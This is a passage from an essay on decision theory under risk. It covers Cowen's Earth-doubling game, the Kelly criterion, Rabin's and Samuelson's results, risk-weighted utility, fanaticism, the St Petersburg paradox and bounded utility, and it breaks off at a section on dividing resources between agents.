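The economist Tyler Cowen put a more extreme version to Sam Bankman-Fried, who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and planned to give away most of his fortune. In *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (2022), an episode of Conversations with Tyler, Bankman-Fried said he felt very strongly that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare. Cowen then described a game with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 per cent chance of destroying everything, and asked whether he would keep playing, double or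 nothing.

Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, but the chance that anything survives n rounds is 0.51ⁿ.

| Rounds | Expected number of Earths | Chance that anything survives | Earths if every round succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 51% | 2 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 0.12% | 1,024 |
| 50 | 2.69 | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |

Bankman-Fried's main caveat was that the Earths should be in universes that don't interact. Otherwise, people from the first Earth might eventually have settled the second, so a copy wouldn't double the value. He didn't decline to keep playing. When Cowen suggested that the game would end in nonexistence, he replied that it might instead end in "an enormously valuable existence".

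On a linear view, playing one more round is always better than stopping, but never stopping destroys everything with probability 1, so there is no best plan. Cramer's coin-tossing game, known as the St Petersburg game, poses a similar problem for a linear view.

Even slightly diminishing returns are enough to justify refusing the first round of Cowen's game. If value is xᵃ, where x is the number of Earths, the gamble is worth 0.51 × 2ᵃ, which is less than the value of keeping one Earth (1) whenever a is below about 0.97. MacAskill's gamble is better than the sure thing when a is above about 0.77. Someone with a = 0.9 would therefore refuse to gamble on doubling the Earth at 51 per cent but accept a 90 per cent risk of extinction for a utopia twenty times the size. Rejecting Cowen's game is weak evidence for a low limit on value, because someone with a very nearly linear view could reject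 it too.

*Getting on a different train*, an essay on effective altruism, connects Cowen's game to a dilemma he set out in 1996. If one option is worse than another in every respect except welfare, and we keep adding welfare to it, then either the additions eventually outweigh everything else, or each further unit comes to matter so little that no amount is enough. The essay suggests avoiding the dilemma by denying that a moral theory can rank every pair of options. This is more promising where welfare competes with something of another kind, such as rights or loyalty to one's family. In Cowen's game, the good outcome is just more of what we already have, so it is harder to say that the options cannot be compared.

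### How much of a fortune to stake

A gambler with money can usually stake part of it, which a civilisation playing Cowen's game cannot. In 1956 the physicist John Kelly worked out what fraction to stake for the fastest long-run growth. Suppose a bet pays even money and wins with probability p, and the gambler stakes a fraction f of their wealth. Wealth is multiplied by 1 + f after a win and by 1 − f after a loss, so with logarithmic utility the expected gain in utility is

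p·ln(1 + f) + (1 − p)·ln(1 − f).

Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives p/(1 + f) = (1 − p)/(1 − f), so f = 2p − 1. A gambler with a 60 per cent chance of winning should stake 20 per cent of their wealth, and one with a 51 per cent chance should stake 2 per cent. A gambler should never stake everything unless certain to win, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

One bet multiplies expected wealth by 1 + f(2p − 1). If p is above one half, this factor rises with f, as Elm Wealth (2016) notes, so a linear agent's best stake is everything. Suppose two gamblers start with $1 and bet 100 times, with a 60 per cent chance of winning each bet. The one who always stakes a fifth of their wealth has an expected final wealth of about $50 and a median of about $7.50. The one who always stakes everything has an expected final wealth of $83 million, but the chance of having anything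 left is less than one in 10²².

Supporters of Kelly's rule argue that, given enough bets, someone who follows it will almost surely end up ahead of anyone using a significantly different strategy. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, adds that it maximises median wealth and minimises the time to reach very large targets, although it can require extremely large bets when the odds are very favourable. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* finds that getting ahead can take quite a large number of bets with risky investments such as new businesses.

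In *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, Samuelson (1971) treats it as a recurring mistake about repeated bets to infer that a policy has higher expected utility because it almost surely leaves the gambler richer. A gambler who stakes everything almost always ends up poorer, but a linear agent also cares about the size of the gain in the rare case of a win. Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, points out that maximising growth is the same as maximising the expected logarithm of wealth, so calling it the only rational policy means calling every other utility function irrational. Kelly's argument therefore gives a linear agent no reason to change its values. It does show that an agent who always stakes everything will almost certainly end up with nothing, and anyone with linear values should be prepared for that.

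A linear agent can still have practical reasons to hold money back. Suppose it has $1 now and will be able to triple up to $1 of its money tomorrow. If it keeps the dollar, it ends up with $3. If it first stakes the dollar on an even-money bet with a 60 per cent chance of winning, it has a 60 per cent chance of ending up with $4 and otherwise ends up with nothing, for an expected $2.40. The agent values final wealth linearly, but it can triple only one dollar tomorrow, so its first dollar today is worth more than its second.

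People who use Kelly's rule often stake less than the full Kelly amount. According to *Extreme risk neutrality isn't always wrong*, a partial defence of risk-neutrality, between a fifth and a half of that amount seems to suit most people's actual preferences. On an even-money bet with a 60 per cent chance of winning, halving the stake from 20 to 10 per cent of one's wealth keeps about three quarters of the growth rate.

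### Repeating a bet

Samuelson once offered some colleagues at lunch a coin flip that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One declined because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. In *Risk and Uncertainty*, Samuelson (1963) argues that this combination can conflict with expected utility theory.

The colleague's offer looks sensible, since a hundred bets have an average payout of $5,000. Stefánsson, in *Is risk aversion irrational?*, puts the chance of losing any money at one in 2,300 and quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's view that nobody sane would turn the package down. But suppose the colleague would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth he could reach along the way. Then however the first 99 bets turn out, he would rather not take the last one, so he should prefer 99 bets to a hundred. By the same reasoning he should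 prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to no bets at all.

The theorem depends heavily on the condition about wealth. If the colleague's utility falls by 2.5 units for each dollar below his present wealth and rises by one unit for each dollar above it, one bet has an expected utility of 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 250 = −25, so he refuses it. Two bets have a quarter chance of winning $400, a half chance of winning $100 and a quarter chance of losing $200, for an expected utility of 100 + 50 − 125 = 25. He can consistently refuse one bet and accept two because, once he is $200 ahead, another bet can't take him below where he started. Samuelson warned against extending the theorem to such cases.

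CARA agents always meet the condition, since wealth doesn't affect their attitude to a bet. The agent accepts a bet with payout X if the average of e^(−αX) is below 1 and refuses if it is above 1. For n independent copies of the bet, this average is raised to the power n, so repetition can't move it from one side of 1 to the other. With Samuelson's stakes, a CARA agent takes any number of bets if α is below about 0.0048 and none if it is above. At α = 0.01, a hundred bets are as bad as losing $3,554 for certain, because the agent gives so much weight to the tiny chance of losing thousands.

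*Risk-Averse AIs* treats this as an advantage of CARA. With many other kinds of risk aversion, an agent that expects to face the same choice repeatedly might decide to act as though it were risk-neutral, and many copies of an agent might agree to do the same. A CARA agent has no reason to do this if the bets are independent. However, the same consistency makes it refuse packages of bets that almost everyone would find attractive.

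Samuelson thought his colleague should have asked for smaller bets instead of more of them. A hundred chances to win $2 or lose $1 pay $50 on average, and even the CARA agent with α = 0.01 values them at $48.87. Similarly, dividing the same ships among more owners reduces the risk to each, but insuring more ships doesn't by itself make an insurer safer, since the largest possible loss grows too.

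### Why concave utility can't explain refusing small bets

Many people would refuse a coin flip that wins $110 or loses $100, and it is tempting to explain this by diminishing returns to money. Rabin (2000), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, proves a calibration theorem that makes the explanation very hard to believe. A simplified version goes as follows:

1. Suppose a person with a concave utility curve refuses the bet at every level of wealth. The next $110 must then be worth no more to them than the last $100.
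2. So across any stretch of $210, the value of an extra dollar falls to at most 10/11 of what it was.
3. Count the value of an extra dollar at present wealth as one unit. The next $210 adds at most 210 units, the $210 after that at most 191, and so on. However much money the person gains, the total is at most 2,310 units.
4. In the other direction, losing $210 costs at least 210 units, and each further $210 costs at least a tenth more than the one before. Losing $1,680 costs at least 2,401 units.
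5. So the person must refuse a coin flip that loses $1,680 or wins any amount whatever.

Almost everyone would accept an even chance of winning a billion dollars or losing $1,680. So a person who turns down the small bet must usually have a reason other than diminishing returns to wealth. One explanation is loss aversion, which means feeling losses more than equal gains, both measured from one's current position. This explanation drops the theorem's assumption that utility depends only on total wealth. The conclusion can also fail if the person would accept the small bet at other levels of wealth, but refusing it across a fairly wide range is enough to imply refusing very favorable large bets.

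The same arithmetic applies to moral value. Suppose someone thinks that, however many good lives there are, an even chance of 110 more or 100 fewer would make things worse because additional lives have diminishing value. They must then also reject an even chance of 1,680 fewer lives or any number more, even trillions. A plausible view with diminishing value must therefore be nearly linear for gambles involving a few hundred lives, even if it is not linear for gambles involving galaxies, so caution about ordinary charitable projects needs some other justification.

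### When donors should be close to risk-neutral

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, Bankman-Fried argued that altruists should take far more risk with money than other people do. His main reason was that a second million dollars does little for its owner but can do about as much for a charitable cause as the first. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that people trying to help the world will probably be overrepresented among the most successful, and maybe also among the least successful. Constantin quotes Bankman-Fried at the start of *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad*, which examines this kind of reasoning.

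This can be right even if a cause has diminishing returns to money. Suppose 1,000 donors each have $1 million for a cause that also receives $100 million from elsewhere, and the good it does grows with the natural logarithm of its total funding. One donor can swap their million for a half chance of $2.2 million. Neither outcome changes the cause's funding by much more than a thousandth, so over that range the good done rises almost in proportion to the money added, and the gamble is nearly 10 per cent better than the sure million. A single donor with $1 billion, offered the same odds, would choose between total funding of $1.1 billion and an even chance of $2.3 billion or $100 million. The sure option raises the logarithm by 2.40 and the gamble by an average of 1.57, so the large donor should decline.

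If all 1,000 small donors gamble independently, the cause receives close to $1.2 billion, and the logarithm rises by about 2.48. This is Samuelson's point about dividing risks. But if their gambles all depend on the same coin, together they face the same gamble as the single donor with $1 billion, and gambling leaves the cause worse off on average.

Being a small donor does not protect against this. Suppose the other 999 have already bet on the coin. Someone who joins them will have extra money to give only when the cause has $2.3 billion and needs it least, whereas someone who keeps their million can give it when the cause has only $100 million. On the logarithmic curve, the sure million does about eleven times as much expected good as the gamble, even though the gamble has the higher average payout. So whether a donor should be risk-neutral depends on how their fortunes move with those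 of the cause's other funders, as well as on how much of the funding they provide. Donors who all made their money in one industry, or who all hold the same stocks, may lose money at the same time.

Bankman-Fried fitted neither condition well. The introduction to his interview with 80,000 Hours called him the biggest single source of funding committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects over the previous two years. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, the loss was large compared with those projects' other funding. He had told Cowen that he could see ways to spend billions a year extremely effectively, which would make returns diminish slowly, but he also thought that funders needed to find more such ways before effective altruism could use all the money it was going to have. The collapse also harmed FTX's customers, whom a calculation that counts only donations leaves out.

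### Valuing linearly and choosing cautiously

Someone can agree that twenty utopias are twenty times as good as one and still refuse MacAskill's gamble, if the right way to choose under risk isn't to maximise expected value. Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility is the best-known rule of this kind. List a gamble's outcomes from worst to best as x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, and let pᵢ be the probability of getting at least xᵢ. The gamble is then worth

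u(x₁) + r(p₂)·[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(pₙ)·[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

As before, r weights the chance of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a gamble is worth what the worse of two independent tries at it would yield on average. MacAskill's gamble is then worth 0.1² × 20 = 0.2, well below the 1 for a guaranteed common-sense utopia, and one round of Cowen's game is worth 0.51² × 2 = 0.52. The agent therefore refuses both, even though its measure of value is linear.

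This separation is meaningful only if the numbers in u come from something other than choices among gambles. MacAskill and Moorhouse define value in terms of gambles, so on their definition a view that ranks guaranteed common-sense utopia above the gamble isn't linear. A defender of Buchak's rule could instead appeal to separability and say that two isolated planets with equally good histories contain twice the value of one. That seems a natural meaning of "twice as good", but showing that value comes in such units requires an argument.

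The main objection is that agents who follow the rule can't carry out their own plans. Take Samuelson's bet again, with linear utility and r(p) = p². One bet is worth −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −25, at any level of wealth. A package of three can lose $300, break even, win $300 or win $600. The chances of doing at least as well as the last three of these are 7/8, 1/2 and 1/8, so the package is worth

−300 + 300 × (0.766 + 0.25 + 0.016) = 9.4.

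The agent therefore accepts three bets as a package. But if it can stop between tosses, it will refuse the third bet whatever happened in the first two, because a single bet is always worth −25. Foreseeing this, it also refuses the second bet and, by the same reasoning, the first. It gains nothing, although it values the package at $9.40. With a hundred tosses, it forgoes a package it values at about $4,150.

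Defenders can reply that the agent should commit itself to the package in advance, if it can. The objection relies on the principle that if an agent would rather not add a bet to any of a package's possible outcomes, it should not want to add the bet to the package. Stefánsson argues that anyone who thinks risk aversion can be rational has good reason to reject this principle. A third bet is bad on its own, but it makes a package of two less risky relative to its average payout. Applying the principle means considering each outcome separately, which misses such effects, so an argument that relies on it begs the question. This seems a fair reply to the charge of irrationality, but an agent that can't commit in advance still loses the money.

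Rejecting expected utility also helps less with small bets than it first appears to. With r(p) = p² and linear utility, an agent refuses to risk $100 for $110 but would risk $1,680 for anything over $5,040, so it avoids the absurd result in Rabin's theorem. However, people rarely face a bet on its own. If the agent's income for the year follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of $10,000, adding the $110 bet raises the average by $5 and the discount for risk by only about 31 cents, so the agent accepts the bet. Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, show more generally that arguments like Rabin's apply to theories other than expected utility.

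Unlike these bets, a gamble with humanity's survival can't be split into many small ones or repeated after a loss. If nothing else of value is at risk, Buchak's rule allows as much caution here as it did when MacAskill's gamble was considered on its own. But the rule only requires a larger prize before the gamble is worth taking. With r(p) = p², a 10 per cent chance of a utopia more than a hundred times the size is still better than a certain common-sense utopia, provided that value is linear.

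## Small chances of enormous value

If value has no upper limit, a gamble that is less likely to succeed just needs a larger prize to justify it. Philosophers call this fanaticism. For any sure good and any probability above zero, there is a finite prize so large that a gamble with that probability of winning it is better than the sure good.

Fanaticism could matter in practice. Russell (2021) notes in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* that, on Bostrom's most conservative estimate, cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one in 10²⁴ would be better than saving 100,000 lives. Someone who chose the risk reduction would let 100,000 people die and almost certainly achieve nothing.

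Under expected utility theory, an unbounded utility function leads to fanaticism. If the gamble has a utility of 0 when it fails, a chance p of a prize y is better than a sure x whenever u(y) is greater than u(x)/p. If u has no upper limit, some prize has that much utility, however small p is. Buchak's rule only changes how large the prize has to be.

The shape of u greatly affects the size of that prize. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a choice between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and a gamble with a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise. Suppose value is proportional to R, the number of star systems put to ideal use, and common-sense utopia counts as one of them. The gamble is then better if the near-best future contains more than 100,000 such systems. Since 10²² are within reach, the gamble is about 10¹⁷ times as good as the guaranteed utopia.

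If value is ln(1 + R) instead, the near-best future would need about 2^100,000 star systems, a number with more than 30,000 digits. On this view, one star system has 1.4 per cent of the value of all 10²², so someone who holds the view would want at least a 1.4 per cent chance of getting them all. A logarithmic view is fanatical in principle, but the reachable universe is much too small for that to affect this choice.

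### The St Petersburg game

In the modern version of Cramer's game, the prize is 2ⁿ units of value if the first heads comes on the nth toss. The chance of that is 1/2ⁿ, so each possible prize contributes 1 unit to the expected value, and the total is infinite. A linear agent would give up any finite amount to play once, although the prize is only 2 units in half of all games.

Bernoulli's logarithm gives a sensible answer for these prizes. The expected logarithm of the prize is the sum of (n·ln 2)/2ⁿ, which is ln 4, so an agent with no other wealth values the game at 4 units. But the problem returns if the prizes are e², e⁴, e⁸ and so on. The first five are about 7, 55, 2,981, 8.9 million and 79 trillion units. Their logarithms are 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, so the expected utility is infinite again.

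The same method works for every unbounded utility function because, for every n, some prize has a utility of at least 2ⁿ. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, trace this observation to the mathematician Karl Menger in 1934. The method fails only if utility has an upper limit, because no gamble's expected utility can then exceed that limit.

The original game has a finite expected value if there is a limit to the prizes anyone could provide. If the prizes stop growing at 10²² star systems, the game is worth only about 74 star systems on a linear view. But this requires certainty about the limit, because any chance of a game without one, however small, makes the expected value infinite again.

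An infinite expected value also leads to odd comparisons. Suppose A and B are independent St Petersburg games. A linear agent would prefer an unplayed ticket for A to whatever finite amount B turns out to pay. That seems to make A better than B, but the same reasoning makes B better than A.

### Recklessness, timidity or intransitivity

Giving up expected utility theory doesn't remove the difficulty. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9 per cent chance of ten years, then for one with a 99.8 per cent chance of 100 years, and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps, the person has less than one chance in 10^21 of getting 10^50,000 years.

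Each swap looks like an improvement, but the last ticket looks far worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of the value of gambles must have at least one of three properties:

- Recklessness, their name for fanaticism: a tiny enough chance is never a reason to refuse, provided that the payoff is large enough.
- Timidity: at some point, no increase in the payoff can make up for a slight fall in its probability, however strictly one defines "slight".
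- Intransitivity: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

If a theory isn't timid, some larger payoff always makes up for a slightly lower probability. Repeating this trade brings the probability down from certainty to any level above zero in a finite number of steps. If "better than" is transitive, the last gamble is better than the sure payoff at the start, so the theory is reckless.

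A bounded utility function makes an agent timid. If x years of life have a utility of 1 − e^(−x/100), the dying person accepts the first three swaps and refuses the fourth. The third ticket offers 1,000 years with a probability of 0.9970, so its expected utility is 0.99696. The fourth has a probability of 0.9960, and because utility stays below 1, its expected utility would be lower than the third's even if it offered a trillion years.

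Someone with logarithmic utility stops after about a thousand swaps, with a 37 per cent chance of 10^1,000 years. But this person isn't timid, because the devil can restart the trading by offering larger payoffs. The number of digits in the payoff has to grow by slightly more than 0.1 per cent to make up for each 0.1 per cent fall in probability.

Someone with intransitive preferences can accept every swap and still prefer the first ticket to the last. But they might then pay a little for each swap and pay again to get the first ticket back. Beckstead and Thomas don't favour rejecting transitivity, though they think it reasonable to become more confident in that response, since their paper raises new problems only for the other two responses.

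### What goes wrong near an upper limit

Beckstead and Thomas argue that timidity has worse consequences than refusing one of the devil's offers. Suppose a rescue machine has a 10 per cent chance of switching on, and saves 1,000 people if it does. An engineer can modify it to save 10,000 people, but 1 per cent of the time it switches on, it will fail and save only 999. Each further modification multiplies the larger number by ten and reduces the smaller number by one, while the failure rate stays the same. After 1,000 modifications, the machine has a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10^1,003 people and otherwise saves nobody. If a timid view doesn't rank this above the original machine, at least one of the modifications can't have been an improvement.

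The effect of distant events is also more extreme than in the case of the ancient Egyptians. Suppose value is 1 − e^(−x), where x counts common-sense utopias, and a galaxy we can't affect is equally likely to contain 40 of them or none. One option creates 40 trillion more here if that galaxy flourishes. The other has a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ of creating 40 here, and can do so only if that galaxy is empty.

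The first option offers a trillion times as many utopias as the second, with ten trillion times the probability. But it adds only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ to expected value, while the second adds 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. Someone who mainly wants flourishing to exist somewhere could accept this result, because the first option helps only when there is already plenty of flourishing. Someone who cares about each of the people involved would find it harder to accept.

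Another case compares two gambles on a fair coin. In the first, heads gives a person 10¹⁰ years of happy life and tails gives them an hour of misery. In the second, heads gives them 10⁸⁰ years of happy life and tails gives them an hour and one second of misery. If the value of 10¹⁰ happy years is already close enough to the upper limit, the extra second of misery outweighs the extra happy years, so the first gamble is better.

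An upper limit on value doesn't rule out betting on tiny chances. Suppose the people of a utopia are almost certain that their past was as good as their present, so that the world already contains 50 units of good. They also give a one-in-a-billion chance to a conspiracy theory on which the past was so terrible that the total is 0. They must choose between adding one unit if the official history is true and adding a thousandth of a unit if the conspiracy theory is true. On the curve 1 − e^(−x), the first option has an expected gain of about 10⁻²² and the second about 10⁻¹², so they should give up the almost certain benefit and bet on the conspiracy theory.

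All of these results depend on outcomes that come very close to the limit. Raising the limit keeps the results away from ordinary choices but does not eliminate them. A limit on how bad outcomes can be creates matching problems, and Beckstead and Thomas find timidity about bad outcomes even less plausible.

### Impossibility results for unbounded utility

Unbounded utility can lead to outright contradictions. Paul Christiano's *Impossibility Results for Unbounded Utilities* derives one from three conditions:

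- Antisymmetry: no two lotteries are each better than the other.
- Unbounded utilities: there is an endless series of prizes, each more than twice as good as the last, so that an even chance of the next prize or nothing is always better than the current prize for sure.
- Dominance: replacing every part of a lottery with something better makes the whole lottery better, even if it has infinitely many parts.

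Suppose a lottery gives a 1/2 chance of nothing, a 1/4 chance of the first prize, a 1/8 chance of the second, and so on. We can replace each result with an even chance of nothing or the next prize up, so that nothing becomes an even chance of nothing or the first prize, the first prize becomes an even chance of nothing or the second, and so on. Each replacement is an improvement, so by dominance the new lottery is better. But every prize has the same chance as before. The chance of the first prize is half of 1/2, or 1/4, the chance of the second is half of 1/4, or 1/8, and so on. The two lotteries are therefore the same, which means the lottery is better than itself.

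This proof doesn't assume that the agent has a utility function, can rank every pair of lotteries or has transitive preferences. Christiano thinks giving up unbounded utilities is by far the easiest response, but he adds that the condition describes what someone cares about, so it isn't clear that the person can simply reject it.

Giving up dominance usually means treating all infinitely good lotteries as incomparable. An agent with an infinite expectation then gains nothing from an extra dollar in every possible world, or from doubling the probability of every good world. Christiano thinks this would affect every decision a realistic agent makes, because such an agent should assign some probability to facing a St Petersburg game.

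If outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good, a weaker form of dominance is enough for a contradiction. It says that if every part of a lottery is better than some fixed outcome, the whole lottery is too, and likewise for "worse". Suppose a lottery has results of +1, −3, +9, −27 and so on, with probabilities of ½, ¼, ⅛, 1/16 and so on. These results contribute +0.5, −0.75, +1.125, −1.6875 and so on to the expected value. If we pair the results from the start, every pair has a negative total, so the lottery is worse than getting nothing. If we instead treat the first result as its own part and pair the rest, every part has a positive total, so the lottery is better than getting nothing.

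Christiano found it hard to think of a more fundamental principle than this weaker form of dominance, though he later became more sympathetic to giving it up. He suggests that someone determined to keep unbounded utilities might do better to stop using probabilities to represent uncertainty.

Commenters on Christiano's post proposed a milder response, keeping utilities unbounded but allowing only beliefs that make expected utility finite. For instance, if each doubling of the stakes makes an outcome a third as likely, each outcome contributes two thirds as much to expected value as the one before, and the sum is finite. Christiano replied that his own beliefs about how many happy people there might be don't seem to behave like this.

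One could also consider only lotteries with finitely many outcomes. But Christiano points out that a child might face infinitely many possible decisions in later life. Even if each decision has finitely many outcomes, the parents' choice of how to raise the child would have infinitely many.

Recklessness also gives infinite payoffs priority over everything else. If a tiny chance of some finite payoff is better than a sure good, the same chance of an infinite payoff must be better too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who have reached the limits of technology and are nearly certain that nobody can produce infinite value. If they are reckless, they will probably spend almost all their resources trying to produce it, rather than building a utopia, until they are completely certain that it is impossible.

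Today the practical effect might be smaller, since a flourishing civilisation is probably the most likely to find a way to produce infinite value. But the reasons for acting would still be strange. For example, the main reason not to smoke would be to improve one's chances of living until someone discovers how to provide infinite value.

### Ignoring tiny chances

In a letter of 1714, Nicolaus Bernoulli, Daniel's cousin, suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. This would rule out the devil's last ticket without limiting how valuable anything can be. But the result depends on how finely one divides the outcomes. Suppose the cut-off is one in a million and a ticket gives a 50% chance of ten happy years. Those years could unfold in billions of slightly different ways, each with a probability below the cut-off. If each way counts as a separate outcome, the ticket is worth nothing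 under this rule.

Beckstead and Thomas describe a version that avoids this problem. It ranks a gamble's outcomes from worst to best and ignores the extremes at both ends, except to break ties, so it makes no difference how one describes the outcomes. If the cut-off is 0.00001, the top and bottom 0.001 per cent of the probability are ignored.

The exact cut-off still matters far too much. The view implies that a probability of 0.0000099 of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives is no better than a probability of 0.0000101 of creating one. Just above the cut-off, the view is still fanatical, because a probability of 0.000011 of a large enough prize is better than any sure good. Nobody has explained why preferring such a gamble should be acceptable at 0.000011 but not at 0.00001. A vague cut-off might soften the objection, since it is also vague which long shots are objectionable.

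It is also unclear whether the cut-off applies to single acts or to whole plans. If a million people can each reduce the risk of extinction by one in a billion, together they can reduce it by one in a thousand. With a cut-off of one in a million, each person could ignore their own contribution, although the joint effect is far above the cut-off. According to a *Summary* of her work, Petra Kosonen argues that longtermism, the view that what we ought to do depends mostly on our effects on the very distant future, can survive even if we discount small probabilities.

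Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* models how much harder it is to influence the future the further away it is. The case for longtermism looks robust if the aim is simply to maximise expected value, but on some plausible empirical assumptions it depends heavily on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs. On those assumptions, someone who rejects fanaticism has reason to doubt that distant effects should guide present choices.

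### What background uncertainty requires

Tarsney's work on stochastic dominance suggests a less arbitrary cut-off. In the earlier example, the probability density of the unknown background value falls by a factor of e every s units. Suppose an agent can either add one unit for sure or take a chance p of a prize. The sure unit multiplies the probability of a very bad total by e^(−1/s). The gamble multiplies it by at least 1 − p, because it has a 1 − p chance of adding nothing. So however large the prize, the gamble can't stochastically dominate the sure unit unless p is at least 1 − e^(−1/s), which is about 1/s when s is large.

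With s = 1,000, a 1 per cent chance of 200 units dominates the sure unit, but a one-in-10,000 chance of any prize doesn't. So dominance requires an agent to take some risks at moderate odds but lets them refuse long shots. The cut-off probability depends on the size of the sure good relative to the agent's uncertainty about the rest of the universe. An agent who is extremely uncertain has a very low cut-off, and may have to accept gambles that look fanatical.

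*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) uses this to argue that we should be fanatical. Harris's *Summary* of the paper gives an example. A donor can spend £1,500 on mosquito nets, which will probably save a life, or on research into simulating brains so that valuable life could continue indefinitely. The technology is probably physically impossible, but the research could have a far higher expected value.

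Wilkinson argues that rejecting fanaticism has even stranger results. Some are close to the problems with timidity, such as declining attractive trade-offs and letting events in ancient Egypt affect present choices. His most original argument concerns the ancient Indus Valley, about which archaeologists know even less than about Egypt:

1. Suppose a sure unit is at least as good as a tiny chance of any prize, so fanaticism is false.
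2. If we are uncertain enough about the value of past lives in the Indus Valley, a large enough prize makes the gamble stochastically dominant. So the gamble is better.
3. If we learned exactly how good those lives were, they would be a fixed background that shouldn't affect the ranking. The gamble would then no longer be better.
4. So we should now prefer the gamble, although we know that after enough research we wouldn't prefer it, whatever the research found.

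The CARA function is an exception. It isn't fanatical, and a known background never affects how it ranks gambles. But it has an upper limit and no lower one, so when s is at least 1/α, both options have an expected utility of minus infinity. Expected utility then can't rank them, and the second step works only if dominance ranks them instead.

Russell shows that fanatics face the same problem. Suppose X and Y are independent St Petersburg games with lives as prizes, and each of Y's possible prizes is one life larger than the corresponding prize in X. Y stochastically dominates X, so it is better. But Y's prize will be some finite number of lives, and once a fanatic learns that number, they will prefer X. So a fanatic prefers Y at first, while knowing that they will prefer X whatever Y's result is.

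Wilkinson's argument relies on the principle that if X wouldn't be better than Y no matter what we learned, then X isn't better than Y now. Since this principle and stochastic dominance together rule out fanaticism, they can't support it. The principle is also a problem for anyone who thinks that some goods are incomparable. Suppose a mountain hike and a good play are incomparable, even if the hike comes with a free sticker. One gamble on a coin flip gives the hike and sticker on heads and the play on tails. Another gives the play on heads and the hike without the sticker on tails. The first gamble offers better prospects overall, but it isn't better given heads or given tails.

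Russell finds a similar contradiction in separability, the main premise in the argument for linear value. The table shows how many good lives someone creates by tossing a bonus coin and then playing a St Petersburg game.

| | Bonus heads, then first heads on toss 1, 2, 3, … | Bonus tails, then first heads on toss 1, 2, 3, … |
|---|---|---|
| W | 2, 4, 8, … | 2, 4, 8, … |
| X | 1, 1, 1, … | 3, 7, 15, … |
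| Y | 3, 7, 15, … | 1, 1, 1, … |
| X and Y together | 4, 8, 16, … | 4, 8, 16, … |

W has a half chance of 2 lives, a quarter chance of 4, an eighth chance of 8, and so on. X and Y each have the same chances of 1, 3, 7, and so on, so W dominates both. If separability holds, a copy of W here and another in a distant galaxy must be better than X here and Y there. But X and Y together create exactly as many lives as the two copies of W, however the coins land.

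If only the number of good lives matters, stochastic dominance is inconsistent with separability when separability covers all gambles. If separability covers only gambles with finitely many outcomes, the two are consistent and together imply fanaticism. The earlier argument from separability to a sum used only finite gambles, so the restricted principle is enough for it. Russell asks what could justify the restricted principle without also justifying the full one, since it seems just as odd for distant galaxies to matter in infinite gambles as in finite ones. He doesn't claim to know whether fanaticism is true.

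### How high the limit could be

Russell describes a view that keeps separability between galaxies and avoids fanaticism. On this view, the value of each galaxy has an upper limit, and the total value is the sum across galaxies. If this applied to each of the 20 billion galaxies within reach, the total would also have an upper limit, but filling ten billion galaxies with the best possible lives would still be twice as good as filling five billion.

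So a view can have an upper limit and still be linear across the galaxies we could reach, or have no upper limit and sharply diminishing returns at that scale. The table shows what four views of R, the number of star systems put to ideal use, imply about the St Petersburg game and about MacAskill and Moorhouse's gamble on 10²² star systems.

| Value | Could some version of the St Petersburg game have infinite value? | Is a 0.001% chance of 10²² star systems better than one for sure? |
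|---|---|---|
| R | Yes | Yes |
| ln(1 + R) | Yes | No |
| 1 − e^(−R/10³⁰) | No | Yes |
| 1 − e^(−R) | No | No |

On the third view, value is almost exactly proportional to resources across everything within reach, so the view's limit on value doesn't make common-sense utopia look any better. Someone with this view would also give up all 10²² star systems for a one-in-a-million chance of 10³⁰, if physics turned out to allow that many. The limit prevents contradictions but still allows bets that most people would call fanatical.

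If value is 1 − e^(−R/k), guaranteed common-sense utopia is better than the 0.001 per cent chance only if k is below about 100,000. The St Petersburg game and Christiano's results give no reason to prefer such a low k to a k of 10³⁰, because any finite k avoids both. The case for a low k has to come from judgements about particular futures, such as that common-sense utopia is already nearly as good as a future can be.

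## Fighting over resources, dividing them and trading them

A fight over resources is a gamble, so what an agent would accept to avoid one depends on whether its returns to resources are linear or diminishing. Suppose two agents each have an even chance of winning a stock of resources, and the loser gets nothing. If the full stock has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of 0, fighting has an expected utility of 0.5. An agent with linear returns would accept half of the stock or more to avoid the fight. An agent whose utility is the square root of its share would accept a quarter or more, because √0.25 = 0.5.

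Two linear agents can agree only on an even split, and neither gains from it. Two square-root agents both gain from any split that gives each of them more than a quarter. A linear agent and a square-root agent both gain from any split that gives the linear agent between a half and three quarters.

### The range of settlements

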